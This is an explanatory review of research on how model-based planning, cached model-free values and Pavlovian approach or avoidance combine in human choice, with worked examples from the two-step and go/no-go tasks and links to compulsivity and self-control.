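In the two-step example, a participant picked A, reached the blue screen by a rare transition and won a coin. Her cached values then put A ahead of B by 0.25, while planning put B ahead by 0.10. In the standard mixture that Daw and colleagues introduced, her net preference for A is:

(1 − w) × 0.25 − w × 0.10 = 0.25 − 0.35w

This equals zero when w is about 0.71. Below that she prefers A, and above it she prefers B.

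Suppose her w is 0.9 when she is rested and 0.5 when she is tired. Her net preference for A is then −0.065 when rested and 0.075 when tired. With β = 5, she picks A 42% of the time when rested and 59% when tired. A smaller change in w can also reverse her preference. When Kool and colleagues raised the stakes in their spaceship task, the median w rose from 0.65 to 0.87, and the same rise would switch her preference from A to B.

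If the coin had followed a common transition, planning would favour A by 0.10 and cached values would favour it by 0.25. The net preference for A would be 0.25 − 0.15w, which is positive for every w from 0 to 1. Tiredness would make her repeat A more often (71% of the time instead of 64%), but her preference would not reverse.

### Telling a shift in control from noise or a new taste

People also choose inconsistently for other reasons. Someone whose w stays at 0.5 still picks A only 59% of the time in the first example, so two of her choices in the same situation would differ almost half the time. More randomness (a lower β) moves every choice probability toward 50% but never past it. If w stays at 0.9 and β drops from 5 to 2, her probability of picking A rises from 42% to 47% after the rare transition and falls from 64% to 56% after the common one, whereas a fall in w raises both probabilities.

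A change of taste can look like a shift in control. Suppose option A usually leads to a pink screen that pays in crisps, option B usually leads to a blue screen that pays in chocolate, and the participant has gone off chocolate. If she picks A and wins chocolate after a rare transition, she leans toward A again because it usually leads to crisps. A fall in w, the weight on model-based control, would also push her toward A. But if she picks B and wins chocolate by the usual route, her new taste makes her less likely to repeat B, whereas a lower w would make her more likely to. An experimenter could also offer her a direct choice between the two snacks. This requires no planning across steps, so it should reveal a new taste but not a shift in w.

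| What changes | After a win by a rare transition | After a win by a common transition | Direct choice between the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning loses influence | Repeats more, and may reverse her preference | Repeats more | Stays the same |
| Choices become more random | Moves toward 50% | Moves toward 50% | Moves toward 50% |
| She goes off the reward she has just won | Repeats more | Repeats less | Switches to the other reward |

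Separating the three requires many trials of each kind from the same person, both rested and tired, and an estimate of w that doesn't vary for unrelated reasons. Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates*, examined how stable such estimates are and used response times as well as choices to improve them.

*Trading mental effort for confidence in the metacognitive control of value-based decision-making* notes that when people choose an item they had rated lower, researchers usually blame unreliable value signals. It proposes that people may instead reassess the options while deliberating. Response times may help distinguish this from a reversal caused by less planning. If people are reassessing, reversals should be more common after longer deliberation, whereas less planning should, if anything, make the choice quicker.

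### When conflict changes the weights

Like most studies, the calculation above assumes that w is the same whether or not the systems agree. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (Lei and Solway, 2022) tested whether disagreement itself changes the weights.

In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a word's ink while the word spells a different colour. Reading the word is so automatic that it slows their answers, and one influential theory holds that the brain detects the conflict and strengthens control over the automatic response. By analogy, Lei and Solway predicted that when the two systems favoured different actions, a larger disagreement would strengthen planning or weaken model-free control. They also expected people to become more cautious.

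They measured disagreement in two ways. *Action conflict* is present when the systems favour different actions and absent otherwise. *Value conflict* is the distance between the two systems' preferences:

value conflict = |planner's value of A minus B − cached value of A minus B|

In the example with the rare transition, value conflict is |−0.10 − 0.25| = 0.35, and there is action conflict. With the common transition, value conflict is |0.10 − 0.25| = 0.15, without action conflict. Value conflict can also be large when there is no action conflict. If cached values favour A by 0.50 and planning favours it by 0.05, value conflict is 0.45 although both systems favour A.

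Lei and Solway used a drift-diffusion model, which describes a choice as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence. The balance of evidence moves back and forth between two boundaries, one for each option, and the person chooses when it reaches one of them. Its average speed and direction, the drift rate, depend on how strongly each system favours an option. The distance between the boundaries represents caution, since more widely spaced boundaries lead to slower choices that depend less on chance. The drift rate for the first choice was:

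drift = (model-free strength × cached value of A minus B) + (planning strength × planner's value of A minus B) + a tendency to repeat the last choice

Here, both strengths and the distance between the boundaries could change with value conflict, action conflict and the combination of the two, whereas in the usual mixture the strengths are constant for each person.

The analysis included 553 people from four sets of participants. Three sets (115, 175 and 84 people) had done the original two-step task. The fourth (179 people) had done the version with two pairs of spaceships, in which planning earns more.

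| | Planning strength | Model-free strength | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value conflict rises, same action favoured | Fell in all four datasets | No clear change | Rose in three of four |
| Value conflict rises, different actions favoured | Fell in the three from the original task | No clear change | Rose in three of four |
| Action conflict is present, whatever its size | No clear change | Fell in three of four | Fell clearly in two of four |

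The main prediction failed. Planning influenced choices less the further the two systems diverged, even when both recommended the same action. People became more cautious, but this also happened when they did not have to choose between actions. The effects of action conflict were weaker, and the fall in model-free strength did not differ significantly from the change in planning strength.

If the result holds, conflict can reverse a choice by itself. Suppose a participant's model-free strength is 1 and her planning strength is 3, giving a w of 0.75. After the rare transition, the drift toward A is 1 × 0.25 − 3 × 0.10 = −0.05, so she leans toward B. Now suppose planning strength falls by 2 for each unit of value conflict (an invented figure). With a conflict of 0.35, her planning strength drops to 2.3, the drift becomes 0.25 − 0.23 = 0.02, and she leans toward A. A researcher who assumed fixed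 weights would attribute the reversal to noise or a generally low w.

This has no obvious benefit for the person. When both systems favour A, planning adds to the drift and speeds up the choice, so weakening it gives up some of that speed. Extra caution could compensate for a weak drift when the systems favour different options, but that reason doesn't apply when they agree. Lei and Solway looked for an explanation in which people were responding sensibly and concluded that none fitted the whole pattern. They recommend building more detailed models of how planning unfolds during a choice. Their own model assumes that both systems supply evidence from the start, although they cite eye-tracking work suggesting that people may begin planning before the trial.

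The bigger problem is that value conflict was closely correlated with the strength of the model-free preference (above 0.9 in the original task). This is probably partly because the transition probabilities were 70% and 30%, which make a planner's preference between A and B only 0.4 times the difference between the best options on the two screens. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the cached values. Planning might weaken whenever the model-free system has a strong preference, even if nothing compares the two systems. Lei and Solway got similar results when they analysed the data that way. The experiment is good evidence that fixed weights are too simple, but much weaker evidence that people detect disagreement between two systems.

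Wagner and colleagues found almost the opposite with practised sequences of key presses, where about half of the participants weakened the habit when it favoured the less rewarding key. In a drift-diffusion model of those choices, evidence started closer to the practised key when it was the better one, as if people had leaned that way in advance. When the practised key was the worse one, evidence for the better key built up more slowly. The participants knew which positions gave larger rewards, so they could tell at once when the practised key was the wrong choice. In the two-step task, both systems estimate rewards that keep changing, and nothing on the screen shows when one of them is wrong.

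### When planning trains the cached values

The systems may also cooperate. If planning updates the cached values between choices, as in Dyna, the two systems may mostly agree by the time a person chooses. *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (Gershman, Markman and Otto, 2014) reports four experiments with students that tested this.

Each experiment had four phases. Participants first learned that one picture (X) led to a green screen and another (Y) led to a blue one. In the second phase they chose only between X, which paid 2 cents, and Y, which paid 1 cent, and soon preferred X. In the third phase they started on the green or the blue screen and learned that the green one paid up to 2 cents and the blue one up to 25 cents. Finally, they made ten more choices between X and Y, without seeing what they earned.

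Participants never made a complete rewarded trip from Y to the blue screen, so ordinary model-free learning cannot raise the value of Y. A planner who realised that only the first choice counted in the last phase should also stay with X, since 2 cents is more than 1. A Dyna learner should switch to Y. If it imagines choosing Y and reaching the blue screen, its new estimate for Y is 1 + 25 = 26. With a learning rate of 0.5, the cached value of Y rises from 1 to 13.5 after one imagined step, while the value of X rises only from 2 to 3.

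In some conditions, participants also had to count high-pitched tones, which left less memory free for anything else.

| Experiment | Condition | Chose Y before | Chose Y at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (119 students) | No counting | 12% | 56% |
| | Counting in phase three | 11% | 41% |
| 2 (172 students) | No counting, 30 trials in phase three | 12% | 53% |
| | Counting, 30 trials | 13% | 33% |
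| | No counting, 50 trials | 11% | 45% |
| | Counting, 50 trials | 10% | 54% |
| 3 (106 students) | Counting in phase three, no rest | 12% | 40% |
| | Counting in phase three, then three minutes' rest | 11% | 54% |
| 4, original instructions (40 students) | No counting | 17% | 55% |
| | Counting during the final choices | 12% | 46% |
| 4, clearer instructions (92 students) | No counting | 10% | 46% |
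| | Counting during the final choices | 8% | 48% |

People switched to Y less when they had to count while learning the new rewards, but extra trials or a rest with quiet piano music restored the switch. Counting during the final choices made no clear difference, and the data were four to five times more likely if it had no effect than if it had one. These results would be expected if people had updated the value of Y earlier, in spare moments, and only looked it up at the end. Simulated Dyna learners that replayed less under memory load showed a similar pattern.

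Gershman and colleagues acknowledge another explanation. Participants may have planned at the end but wrongly believed that the second screen still mattered, because the opening instructions had told them to take it into account. Counting could then have reduced switching by making the new rewards harder to learn, and participants who counted did learn them less well. However, those with 50 trials also learned less well when counting and still switched as often as the others. This explanation also doesn't easily account for the benefit of resting, since participants learned nothing new while they rested.

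The evidence is better for planning ahead of time than for cached values. A student who worked out during the piano music that "Y leads to the big money" could have passed all these tests by remembering that conclusion, without storing a running estimate of reward. The effects of counting in the first experiment and resting in the third were also barely statistically significant.

#### Values for shapes that don't matter

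A later study, *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* (Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar, 2022), tested whether planning influences values that a planner has no reason to keep. In it, 26 people did a two-step task that began with a choice between two coloured shapes. The colour determined which screen was likely to follow, and the shape had no effect. Participants knew this, but after each trial they had to rate how likely one of the shapes, now shown in grey, was to be rewarding at that moment.

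The ratings rose after a reward, as simple model-free learning would predict, although they should have stayed level. They also depended on the transition. A shape was rated higher after the common route than the rare one if there was a reward, and lower if there was not. Participants seemed to credit the result to the choice that would normally have led there. Doody and colleagues compare this to taking an umbrella out on a summer's day when it happens to rain, from which a person who knows the seasons would learn to carry an umbrella in winter rather than in summer.

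In a second experiment, 21 people did not know that colour mattered. Rewards affected both their choices and their ratings, but neither showed any influence of the transitions. Many had invented their own rules, for example that shapes with an odd number of sides paid better.

Doody and colleagues interpret the ratings as model-free values that planning had altered. They argue that participants were unlikely to be relying on memory of the original trial, since more than five trials had passed on average. But a rating is a considered judgement, and someone asked to rate a useless shape may well use whatever they remember about it. The altered ratings also had no detectable effect on which shapes the informed participants chose. The study shows that knowledge of a task can affect people's estimates of things they know are irrelevant, but not that these estimates guide behaviour.

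*Retrospective model based inference guides model free credit assignment* examines a similar process in choices where people work out only afterwards what led to a reward, as when someone realises later which restaurant made a delicious dish.

### Why retraining would shrink the disagreement

Suppose the participant who won on the blue screen has a short break and thinks through both options. Each time she does, their cached values move halfway toward the planner's values of 0.575 for A and 0.675 for B.

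| Rounds of thinking | Cached value of A | Cached value of B | Value conflict | She prefers B if w is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.350 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.663 | 0.588 | 0.175 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.619 | 0.631 | 0.088 | Any value of w |

After two rounds, both systems favour B, so tiredness can no longer reverse her preference. To a researcher, she would seem to be planning even if she only looked up cached values. *Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay* modelled people this way, with simulated learners that made purely model-free choices but used a model to adjust their values between trials.

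Disagreement should therefore be greatest just after something changes and shrink as people have time to think it over, provided nothing else changes in the meantime. In the two-step task, the next outcome (a coin or nothing) arrives within seconds, which leaves far less time to think than someone has in the evening after a change to their daily routine.

Time doesn't remove every disagreement, because a single cached value can't suit two situations that call for different answers. *The roles of online and offline replay in planning* mixed trials of one move with trials of two, so the best first move could change from one trial to the next. A Dyna learner could keep up only by storing separate responses for the two kinds of trial and switching between them. This may explain why the results seemed at odds with those of Gershman and colleagues, whose participants had several minutes to change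 their preference once. The two systems can also agree and both be wrong. If a participant has the transitions the wrong way round, thinking them over will build the same mistake into their cached values.

### One planner with a faulty map

Feher da Silva and Hare question whether there is a second system to disagree with, since a planner with the wrong idea of the task can look partly model-free. The reversal from B to A is easy to reproduce this way. Let p be the probability, in the participant's mind, that A leads to the blue screen, and suppose that B leads there with probability 1 − p. The best option on the blue screen is worth 0.25 more than the best one on the pink screen, so her preference for A is:

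(2p − 1) × 0.25

With the correct p of 0.3, this is −0.10, and she prefers B. If the rare transition makes her suspect that the screens have swapped and her p rises to 0.6, it becomes 0.05, and she prefers A. She has planned both times, and her preference changes because her belief about where A leads has changed, although this can look like a conflict between systems or a fall in w.

This reading also affects the results of Lei and Solway, who assumed that each person planned with the true probabilities of 70% and 30% when they calculated value conflict. If someone had a different model of the task, the calculated conflict would be the difference between two values that the researchers had computed but the person had not. Planning would then seem to weaken wherever the assumed model was most wrong.

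It is less clear how much model-free control remains on this view. The 2019 preprint, *Humans are primarily model-based and not model-free learners*, concluded that well-instructed people show "little, if any, model-free influence". The published version, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Hare and Feher da Silva, 2020), changed the phrase to "simple model-free influence", which leaves room for more complicated kinds, such as cached values trained by planning.

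People can also know where their actions lead without using this knowledge to choose. In *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, participants had to move the cursor down the screen before the second picture appeared on one side or the other. They could save time by moving toward the side where they expected it, and their movements revealed knowledge of the transitions that their choices did not. A defender of the single-planner view can reply that a person's model includes beliefs about rewards as well as transitions. Someone who thinks rewards are random from one trial to the next has no reason to return to a screen where she was just rewarded, even if she knows how to get there.

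The effect of memory load is harder to explain as a mistaken belief. In *The Curse of Planning*, the same people planned on ordinary trials but hardly at all when they had to remember two numbers, which shouldn't change their beliefs about where A leads. A single planner might use a simpler map when she is busy, perhaps one that contains only her first choice and the final reward. But that map would lead to the same choices as a cached value, and her choices would still depend on how much else she had to think about, even when the facts were the same.

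## Automatic approach and avoidance as a third influence

Some mistakes come from automatic approach or avoidance rather than from a faulty plan or an outdated cached value. *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* (Dorfman and Gershman, 2019) describes a classic experiment by Hershberger in which newborn chicks saw a cup of food that moved away whenever they walked toward it. The chicks could get the food only by walking away from it, and they struggled to learn this.

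The chicks kept approaching the cup because they saw food. A planner who knew how the cup moved would have turned around, and a model-free learner would eventually have stopped because approaching never got it the food. Psychologists call the chicks' behavior a *Pavlovian response*, which is automatic approach to signs of reward or withdrawal from signs of harm, whether or not it helps. Pavlovian responses depend on what the animal expects to happen, while *instrumental* actions, including planned and cached ones, depend on what the action achieves. Pigeons likewise peck at a light that comes on before food, although pecking does nothing to bring the food, and some keep pecking even when each peck cancels it.

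Dayan and Seymour explain in *Values and actions in aversion* that these responses evolved, so an animal doesn't have to learn them. The responses usually help people too, but they can make a pedestrian freeze in front of an oncoming car, or make a hunter move toward prey too soon and scare it off.

### Acting and holding still

To measure this influence in people, Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012) varied the correct action independently of whether participants could win or lose money. In *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, 47 adults saw four abstract pictures, 60 times each. After each picture, a circle appeared on one side of the screen, and participants either pressed the key for that side ("go") or did nothing ("no-go"). Pressing was correct for two of the pictures, and doing nothing was correct for the other two. Within each pair, participants could win £1 on one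 picture and lose £1 on the other. The correct choice won the £1 or avoided the loss 80% of the time, and the wrong choice did so 20% of the time. Participants had to learn the correct choice for each picture by trial and error.

People were better at pressing to win than to avoid a loss, and better at holding still to avoid a loss than to win. Someone who learned only from the results of their actions should find winning and avoiding losses equally easy, whether they had to press or hold still. *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning* (Guitart-Masip, Economides and colleagues, 2013) gives exact figures from 90 volunteers who did the same task. A third took a placebo, a third took L-DOPA, which raises dopamine, and a third took citalopram, which affects serotonin, another chemical messenger.

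| Right choice | Placebo | L-DOPA | All three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press to win | 95.5% | 91.7% | 93.6% |
| Press to avoid losing | 77.6% | 83.7% | 81.9% |
| Hold still to win | 53.6% | 64.8% | 53.9% |
| Hold still to avoid losing | 85.6% | 77.3% | 79.4% |

When people had to hold still to win, they did little better than guessing. *Acute stress selectively impairs learning to act* reports a similar accuracy of 58.3% for this condition. Individual results varied widely. In the 2012 experiment, 26 of the 47 participants mastered all four pictures, and Guitart-Masip, Duzel and colleagues (2014) note in *Action versus valence in decision making* that some people scored far below chance when they had to hold still to win. With full instructions and plenty of practice, people chose correctly more than 95% of the time, but the threat of a loss still slowed their presses.

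L-DOPA reduced the bias. The gap between the two pressing conditions fell from 18 percentage points with the placebo to 8 with the drug, and the gap between the two holding-still conditions fell from 32 points to about 13. This was unexpected, since researchers usually link dopamine to vigorous approach. The same dose had increased planning in the experiment by Wunderlich and colleagues, and both results would make sense if the drug helps the prefrontal cortex control behaviour.

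### A push added to the value of pressing

The usual model adds a share of the picture's value to the value of pressing:

value of pressing = cached value of pressing + general tendency to press + π × value of the picture

value of holding still = cached value of holding still

The picture's value is a running estimate of the results that have followed it, regardless of what the person did. The share, π, is constant for each person.

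Suppose a participant has to hold still to win, and a win counts as 1. After enough experience of both choices, her cached values are 0.8 for holding still and 0.2 for pressing. Let π be 0.8, and ignore the general tendency to press. While she still presses on half the trials, she wins half the time, so the picture is worth 0.5. Pressing is then worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and she leans toward holding still. As she holds still more often, she wins more, which raises the picture's value and therefore the value of pressing. If she holds still every time, the picture is worth 0.8 and pressing is worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84. She then leans toward pressing, which would cut her chance of winning from 80% to 20%.

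For a picture that calls for pressing to avoid a loss, success has the opposite effect. If she presses every time, she loses on only 20% of trials, so the picture's value is just −0.2, which hardly discourages her from pressing. This difference, together with the general tendency to press, would help explain why people had much more trouble holding still to win than pressing to avoid a loss.

Of the six models in the 2012 study, the one with this Pavlovian term explained the choices best. Letting sensitivity to wins and losses differ did not reproduce the pattern. However, Dorfman and Gershman cite work by Swart and colleagues suggesting that part of the bias arises during learning. People learned faster from a reward after pressing than after holding still, and more slowly from a punishment after holding still than after pressing. Learning this way distorts the cached values, whereas in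 the usual model the cached values are sound and the Pavlovian push overrides them.

### What sets the strength of the pull

Dorfman and Gershman propose that the pull should be stronger when people have little control over rewards. They compare two ways of predicting a reward, one from the cue alone and one from the cue and the action. The second can account for differences between actions, but with little experience it is more easily distorted by chance outcomes. If actions make no difference, the cue-only prediction is just as accurate and less prone to this distortion, so it should have more influence.

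They tested this in two online experiments, which analysed data from 185 and 129 people. Participants learned to press for one coloured square and hold still for another, each with a 75% chance of a reward for the right choice. For a third square, pressing earned a reward 50% of the time in the low-control condition and 80% in the high-control condition. The bias toward pressing, measured on the other two squares, was stronger with low control in both experiments. A general habit of pressing can't explain this, because the high-control condition rewarded pressing more often. The bias also faded with practice, as the theory predicts.

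The effects were small (d = 0.31 and 0.18) and barely statistically significant, and neither experiment included punishments. Dorfman and Gershman excluded 140 of the 454 people they recruited for poor accuracy, including anyone who scored below 30% in any condition. This may have removed some of the people with the strongest bias.

In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (2025), Mahajan, Tong and colleagues suggest why a learner might benefit from such a bias. If a learner adds rewards and pains into one total, later gains can offset early injuries, but an animal that dies from an injury never gets those gains. A separate memory of harm, which rewards can't erase, would make the animal more careful.

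Mahajan and colleagues simulated a learner crossing a grid with painful squares on the way to a reward. A fear system recorded only the pain and pushed the learner to withdraw. When this system had half the influence on each choice, the learner suffered less pain but took more steps to reach the reward. When it had 90%, the learner did badly on both counts because it kept losing track of the goal. The best compromise was to let the fear system's influence rise and fall with the size of recent prediction errors. This made the learner cautious in unfamiliar surroundings and bolder once it knew them. It was almost as safe as with a constant half share, and much quicker. Mahajan and colleagues accept that a single system with a greater sensitivity to punishment might behave similarly.

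Their evidence from people is weaker. In virtual reality, 28 volunteers tried to avoid painful shocks by choosing whether to touch a jellyfish or pull their hand back. For two of the four kinds of jellyfish, the chance of a shock in the first half of the session was 50% whatever they chose. In the second half, the right choice avoided the shock 80% of the time. Direct tests of choices and response times found no significant Pavlovian effect. A model with a flexible Pavlovian bias did fit better than one with a constant bias, and the estimated bias fell during the session. But volunteers always had more control in the second half, so practice or the passage of time could also explain the fall.

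### Can the task measure a person?

Many studies use the go/no-go task to compare people with and without psychiatric symptoms, which makes sense only if each person's score is fairly stable over time. *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* (Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues, December 2025) reviews earlier evidence that it is not. When people repeated the task after 6 to 18 months, the correlation between their two estimates of Pavlovian bias was only 0.10, so the first estimate barely predicted the second. Another study found a correlation of 0.25 after two weeks.

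Zorowitz and colleagues turned the task into a game about repairing robots, which 103 people played several times over four weeks. Many became almost perfect, which left little room for differences between people, and the reliability of one measure was as low as 0.379. A second version, with 110 people, replaced the 8 robots that each appeared 30 times with 24 that each appeared 8 to 12 times, so participants had to keep learning. The reliability of the model's measures rose to between 0.696 and 0.989.

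The new figures aren't directly comparable with the old ones, because the statistical method also corrects for measurement noise. Still, the redesign makes the task much more useful for studying individuals. Weak or conflicting links with symptoms in older studies may partly reflect poor measurement. The average bias across a group is better established, because it has appeared in several independent samples.

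### The pull of immediate rewards

A person may plan to go home before an exam and then accept another drink when a friend offers one. In *Pavlovian impatience*, Burghoorn, Scheres and colleagues (2024) tested whether immediate rewards trigger stronger approach than delayed ones. They first found the amount of money today that each of 184 people valued about as much as €28 in 120 days, which averaged about €13. Participants then learned which gems to collect by pressing a key and which to leave, with either the immediate or the delayed reward at stake.

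Participants pressed on about 60% of trials with the immediate reward and 52% with the delayed one, although they had earlier chosen as if the two were equally good. So how readily someone reaches for a reward doesn't reliably show how much they value it. The extra pressing for the immediate reward was clear on trials where participants should have held still. It was smaller, and not significant on its own, on trials where they should have pressed, but the effect didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of trial.

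The immediate reward didn't make people press faster, and some participants showed the opposite bias. The same researchers had found no effect of delay in an earlier experiment, in which the cues were irrelevant to the task. The 2024 result is reasonable evidence that Pavlovian approach contributes to impatience, but probably as one cause among several.

Burghoorn, Scheres and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to mental health in *Intertemporal Pavlovian biases and links with mental health in the general population*, a study of 389 people. They predicted a stronger bias in people who had trouble controlling their eating, but thought it might be weaker or even reversed in people who restrict their food, since dieting requires strong control over immediate temptations.

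### Plans that stop at a loss

Pavlovian responses may also affect planning itself. Planners have to leave some paths unexplored, and Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) proposed in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* that people tend to stop thinking about a path when they come to a large loss. Suppose one path leads to a loss of 70 points and then a gain of 140, for a total of 70, while another leads to two gains of 20, for a total of 40. Someone who stops at the loss values the first path at −70 and takes the second.

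Forty-six people planned routes of two to eight moves between six boxes, with two possible moves from each box. Some moves carried a large loss of 140, 100 or 70 points, depending on the group. In the 140-point group, people could stop planning at a large loss without lowering their score, because there was always an equally good route that avoided it. Stopping there lowered the score most in the 70-point group. In a model fitted to the choices, people in all three groups were estimated to be more likely to stop planning after a large loss than elsewhere, and there was no evidence that they did this less when it lowered their score more. However, with only 15 or 16 people per group, a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

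Disliking losses doesn't fully explain the result. Participants weighted a loss about 1.4 times as heavily as an equal gain, but pruning was still needed to explain their choices after allowing for this. They also sometimes accepted an early loss on a short route to reach a larger reward. *Computational Mechanisms Underlying Multi-Step Planning Deficits in Methamphetamine Use Disorder*, which used a version of the task, also found that a model with pruning explained choices best.

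Huys and colleagues found a second automatic influence. One box was often a stop on the way to a reward of 140 points, but participants lost 20 points by moving there. Moving there made sense with two or more moves left. With only one move left, participants could no longer reach the reward and should have made the other move, which gained 20 points. They still moved to the box on about 40% of these trials. Past rewards seem to have made the box itself attractive, even when moving there could only lose them points.

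### Pavlovian responses can use a map too

In the go/no-go model, the value of a picture is cached. Dayan and Berridge (2014) argue in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that Pavlovian learning can also be model-based. The review by O'Doherty and colleagues describes a similar division.

Suppose the smell of coffee draws a man toward a café, and he then loses his taste for coffee. If the pull comes from a cached value for the smell, it will continue for a while. If it comes from expecting coffee and depends on what coffee is now worth to him, it will stop at once. This second kind of pull can still be Pavlovian, because while he likes coffee, the smell may draw him to the door even when he knows the café is closed.

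Pavlovian control is therefore not simply a third item on a list with model-based and model-free control. One distinction is how a person predicts value, and the other is whether that value guides an action chosen for its results or triggers an automatic response:

| | Cached value | Value worked out from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Action chosen for its results | Repeats what has paid before | Changes when the outcome loses its value or the action stops working |
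| Automatic response to a cue | Approaches the cue even after the reward has lost its value | Stops approaching when the reward loses its value, but may approach when this achieves nothing |

In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) trained rats to expect food after a cue and then let them eat until they were full. The cue immediately triggered less dopamine release, before the rats had experienced it again with food they no longer wanted. A single cached value for the cue could not have changed so soon. But *Reward Bases* describes a learner that reproduces a similar immediate drop without searching a model. It stores a separate value for each kind of reward and weights each value by how much the animal currently wants that reward.

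## Differences between people, in the clinic and in daily life

In most of these experiments, some participants planned far more than others. Such differences interest psychiatrists because they may help explain compulsions, which are actions that people keep repeating despite the harm to themselves. A man with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may wash his hands until they bleed, even though he accepts that they are clean, much as a rat may keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. One popular theory holds that people with compulsions plan too little and so act out of habit.

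Early studies found weaker planning in people with OCD, drug addiction and binge-eating disorder, which seemed to link it to compulsion. Later studies also found it in people with social anxiety disorder, which has no obvious compulsive element. Many patients also have several disorders at once, so comparing diagnoses could not show which symptoms were linked to weaker planning.

### Compulsive behaviour across diagnoses

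Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, gave symptom questionnaires to the general public instead of grouping people by diagnosis. They recruited people in the United States through an online job site, and everyone did the two-step task after passing a short test on its rules. In the first sample of 548, people with more OCD symptoms planned less, though the result was barely significant (p = 0.049). Depression and anxiety symptoms were not clearly related to planning.

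A second sample of 1,413 people answered nine questionnaires. Those who had more symptoms of OCD, eating disorders or alcohol addiction, or were more impulsive, planned less. Planning had no clear link with depression, anxiety, social anxiety, apathy or schizotypy (odd experiences and beliefs that resemble mild psychosis).

Many of these questionnaires overlap. Depression and anxiety scores, for example, had a correlation of 0.81. Gillan and colleagues therefore used factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer in similar ways, to reduce the 209 questions to three dimensions. One of them, "compulsive behaviour and intrusive thought", drew mainly on the questions about OCD, eating disorders and alcohol. Each standard deviation increase in this dimension was associated with 17% less planning (p < 0.001), after adjusting for age, gender and IQ. The other two dimensions,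 anxious depression and social withdrawal, did not predict planning when tested alone.

The link between impulsivity and weak planning may simply reflect low motivation. Some of the questions that best predicted weak planning were about disliking puzzles and complex problems, and people who dislike puzzles may not try very hard at the two-step task. Low motivation is less likely to explain the link between compulsivity and weak planning. Donegan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Using smartphones to optimise and scale-up the assessment of model-based planning*, cite an experiment in which larger rewards made people plan more but did not change that link.

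### A consistent but very small effect

Nine other questionnaires, or another way of grouping the answers, might have produced different dimensions. Fox, Teckentrup and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive arbitration between candidate dimensions of psychopathology*, tested this in five datasets with 4,990 people, including the 1,413 from the earlier study. They built 7,665 alternative dimensions from every combination of the nine questionnaires. Only eight of them predicted planning better than the original compulsivity dimension, and the best was hardly any better.

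A general factor, which reflects how many psychiatric symptoms of any kind a person has, did not significantly predict planning in any of the five datasets, whereas the compulsivity dimension did in all five. Mental health problems in general therefore don't explain the link between compulsivity and planning.

However, the effect was very small. Compulsivity accounted for about 1.4% of the variation in planning that remained after allowing for age, gender, education or IQ, and the other two dimensions, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.12. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 45% of people who are one standard deviation above average in compulsivity still plan more than the average person, so nobody could use the task to tell whether a particular person is compulsive. The 17% drop sounds much larger because it is a percentage of the average planning score, and individual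 scores vary widely around that average.

A large sample also doesn't remove the bias that Kastner and colleagues found. More compulsive people switch more often after a win, which can make them seem to plan less.

### Symptoms and diagnoses in patients

Gillan, Kalanthroff and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of the Association Between Goal-Directed Planning and Self-reported Compulsivity*, tested whether the link between compulsivity and weaker planning also holds in patients. They studied 285 people with OCD, generalised anxiety disorder (persistent and excessive worry) or both. Patients who rated themselves as more compulsive showed weaker planning (p = 0.003), even after allowing for diagnosis. Having OCD did not predict weaker planning (p = 0.18). When 110 of the patients repeated the study, on average more than a year later, the link with self-rated compulsivity appeared again (p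 = 0.04). The study had no healthy comparison group, so the results don't show whether patients as a whole plan less than other people.

In these patients, compulsions and obsessive thoughts formed two separate dimensions, and only compulsions were associated with weaker planning. The 2016 study could not separate the two, so this result gives less reason to link weak planning to obsessive thoughts. The more compulsive patients also did worse on a card-sorting test of mental flexibility and a test of abstract reasoning. Weak planning may therefore be one sign of a broader difficulty with demanding tasks.

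### Giving in to desires

If the two-step task measures something that matters outside the laboratory, good planners should be better at sticking to their goals. *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control* tested this in 236 people. Either before or after the task, a phone prompted them eight times a day for a week to report whether they had felt a desire in the past hour, how strong it was, whether it conflicted with another goal and whether they had given in.

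Participants had felt a desire in about 72% of the 13,190 reports analyzed. About 40% of these desires conflicted with a goal, and participants gave in to 56% of the conflicting desires.

The weighting parameter w did not predict whether people gave in, either alone or in combination with their impulsivity or compulsivity. The researchers also recorded the brain's electrical activity during the task and measured how much its response to a result depended on the preceding transition, which they took as a sign of planning. That measure did not predict giving in, and neither did impulsivity or compulsivity.

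Only combinations of these measures gave significant results. A stronger early brain response went with giving in less often in less compulsive people, but more often in more compulsive people unless they were also very impulsive. This is weak evidence, because only two of the six combinations tested were significant (p = 0.033 and 0.037), and a simpler model without them fitted slightly better. Neither the brain responses nor the personality scores predicted anything when the analysis included only desires that conflicted with a goal, the cases that call for self-control.

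The participants were young and well educated, and the study excluded people with any of several serious disorders. The participants may have differed too little from one another for a modest effect to show.

### Keeping an intention to drink less

*Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* tested whether planning helps people do what they have already decided to do. The study followed 67 people with mild to severe alcohol use disorder, none of whom wanted to stop drinking. After doing the two-step task once, they used a phone to report what they had drunk, and every eight days they said whether they intended to drink less than usual. They provided usable data for 272 days on average.

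People with a higher w drank less in weeks when they intended to cut down than in weeks when they had no particular intention, and the intention made less difference for people with a low w (p = 0.001 for the interaction). The result remained after controlling for reasoning, working memory and mental speed. It seemed to come from more days without alcohol rather than smaller amounts on drinking days.

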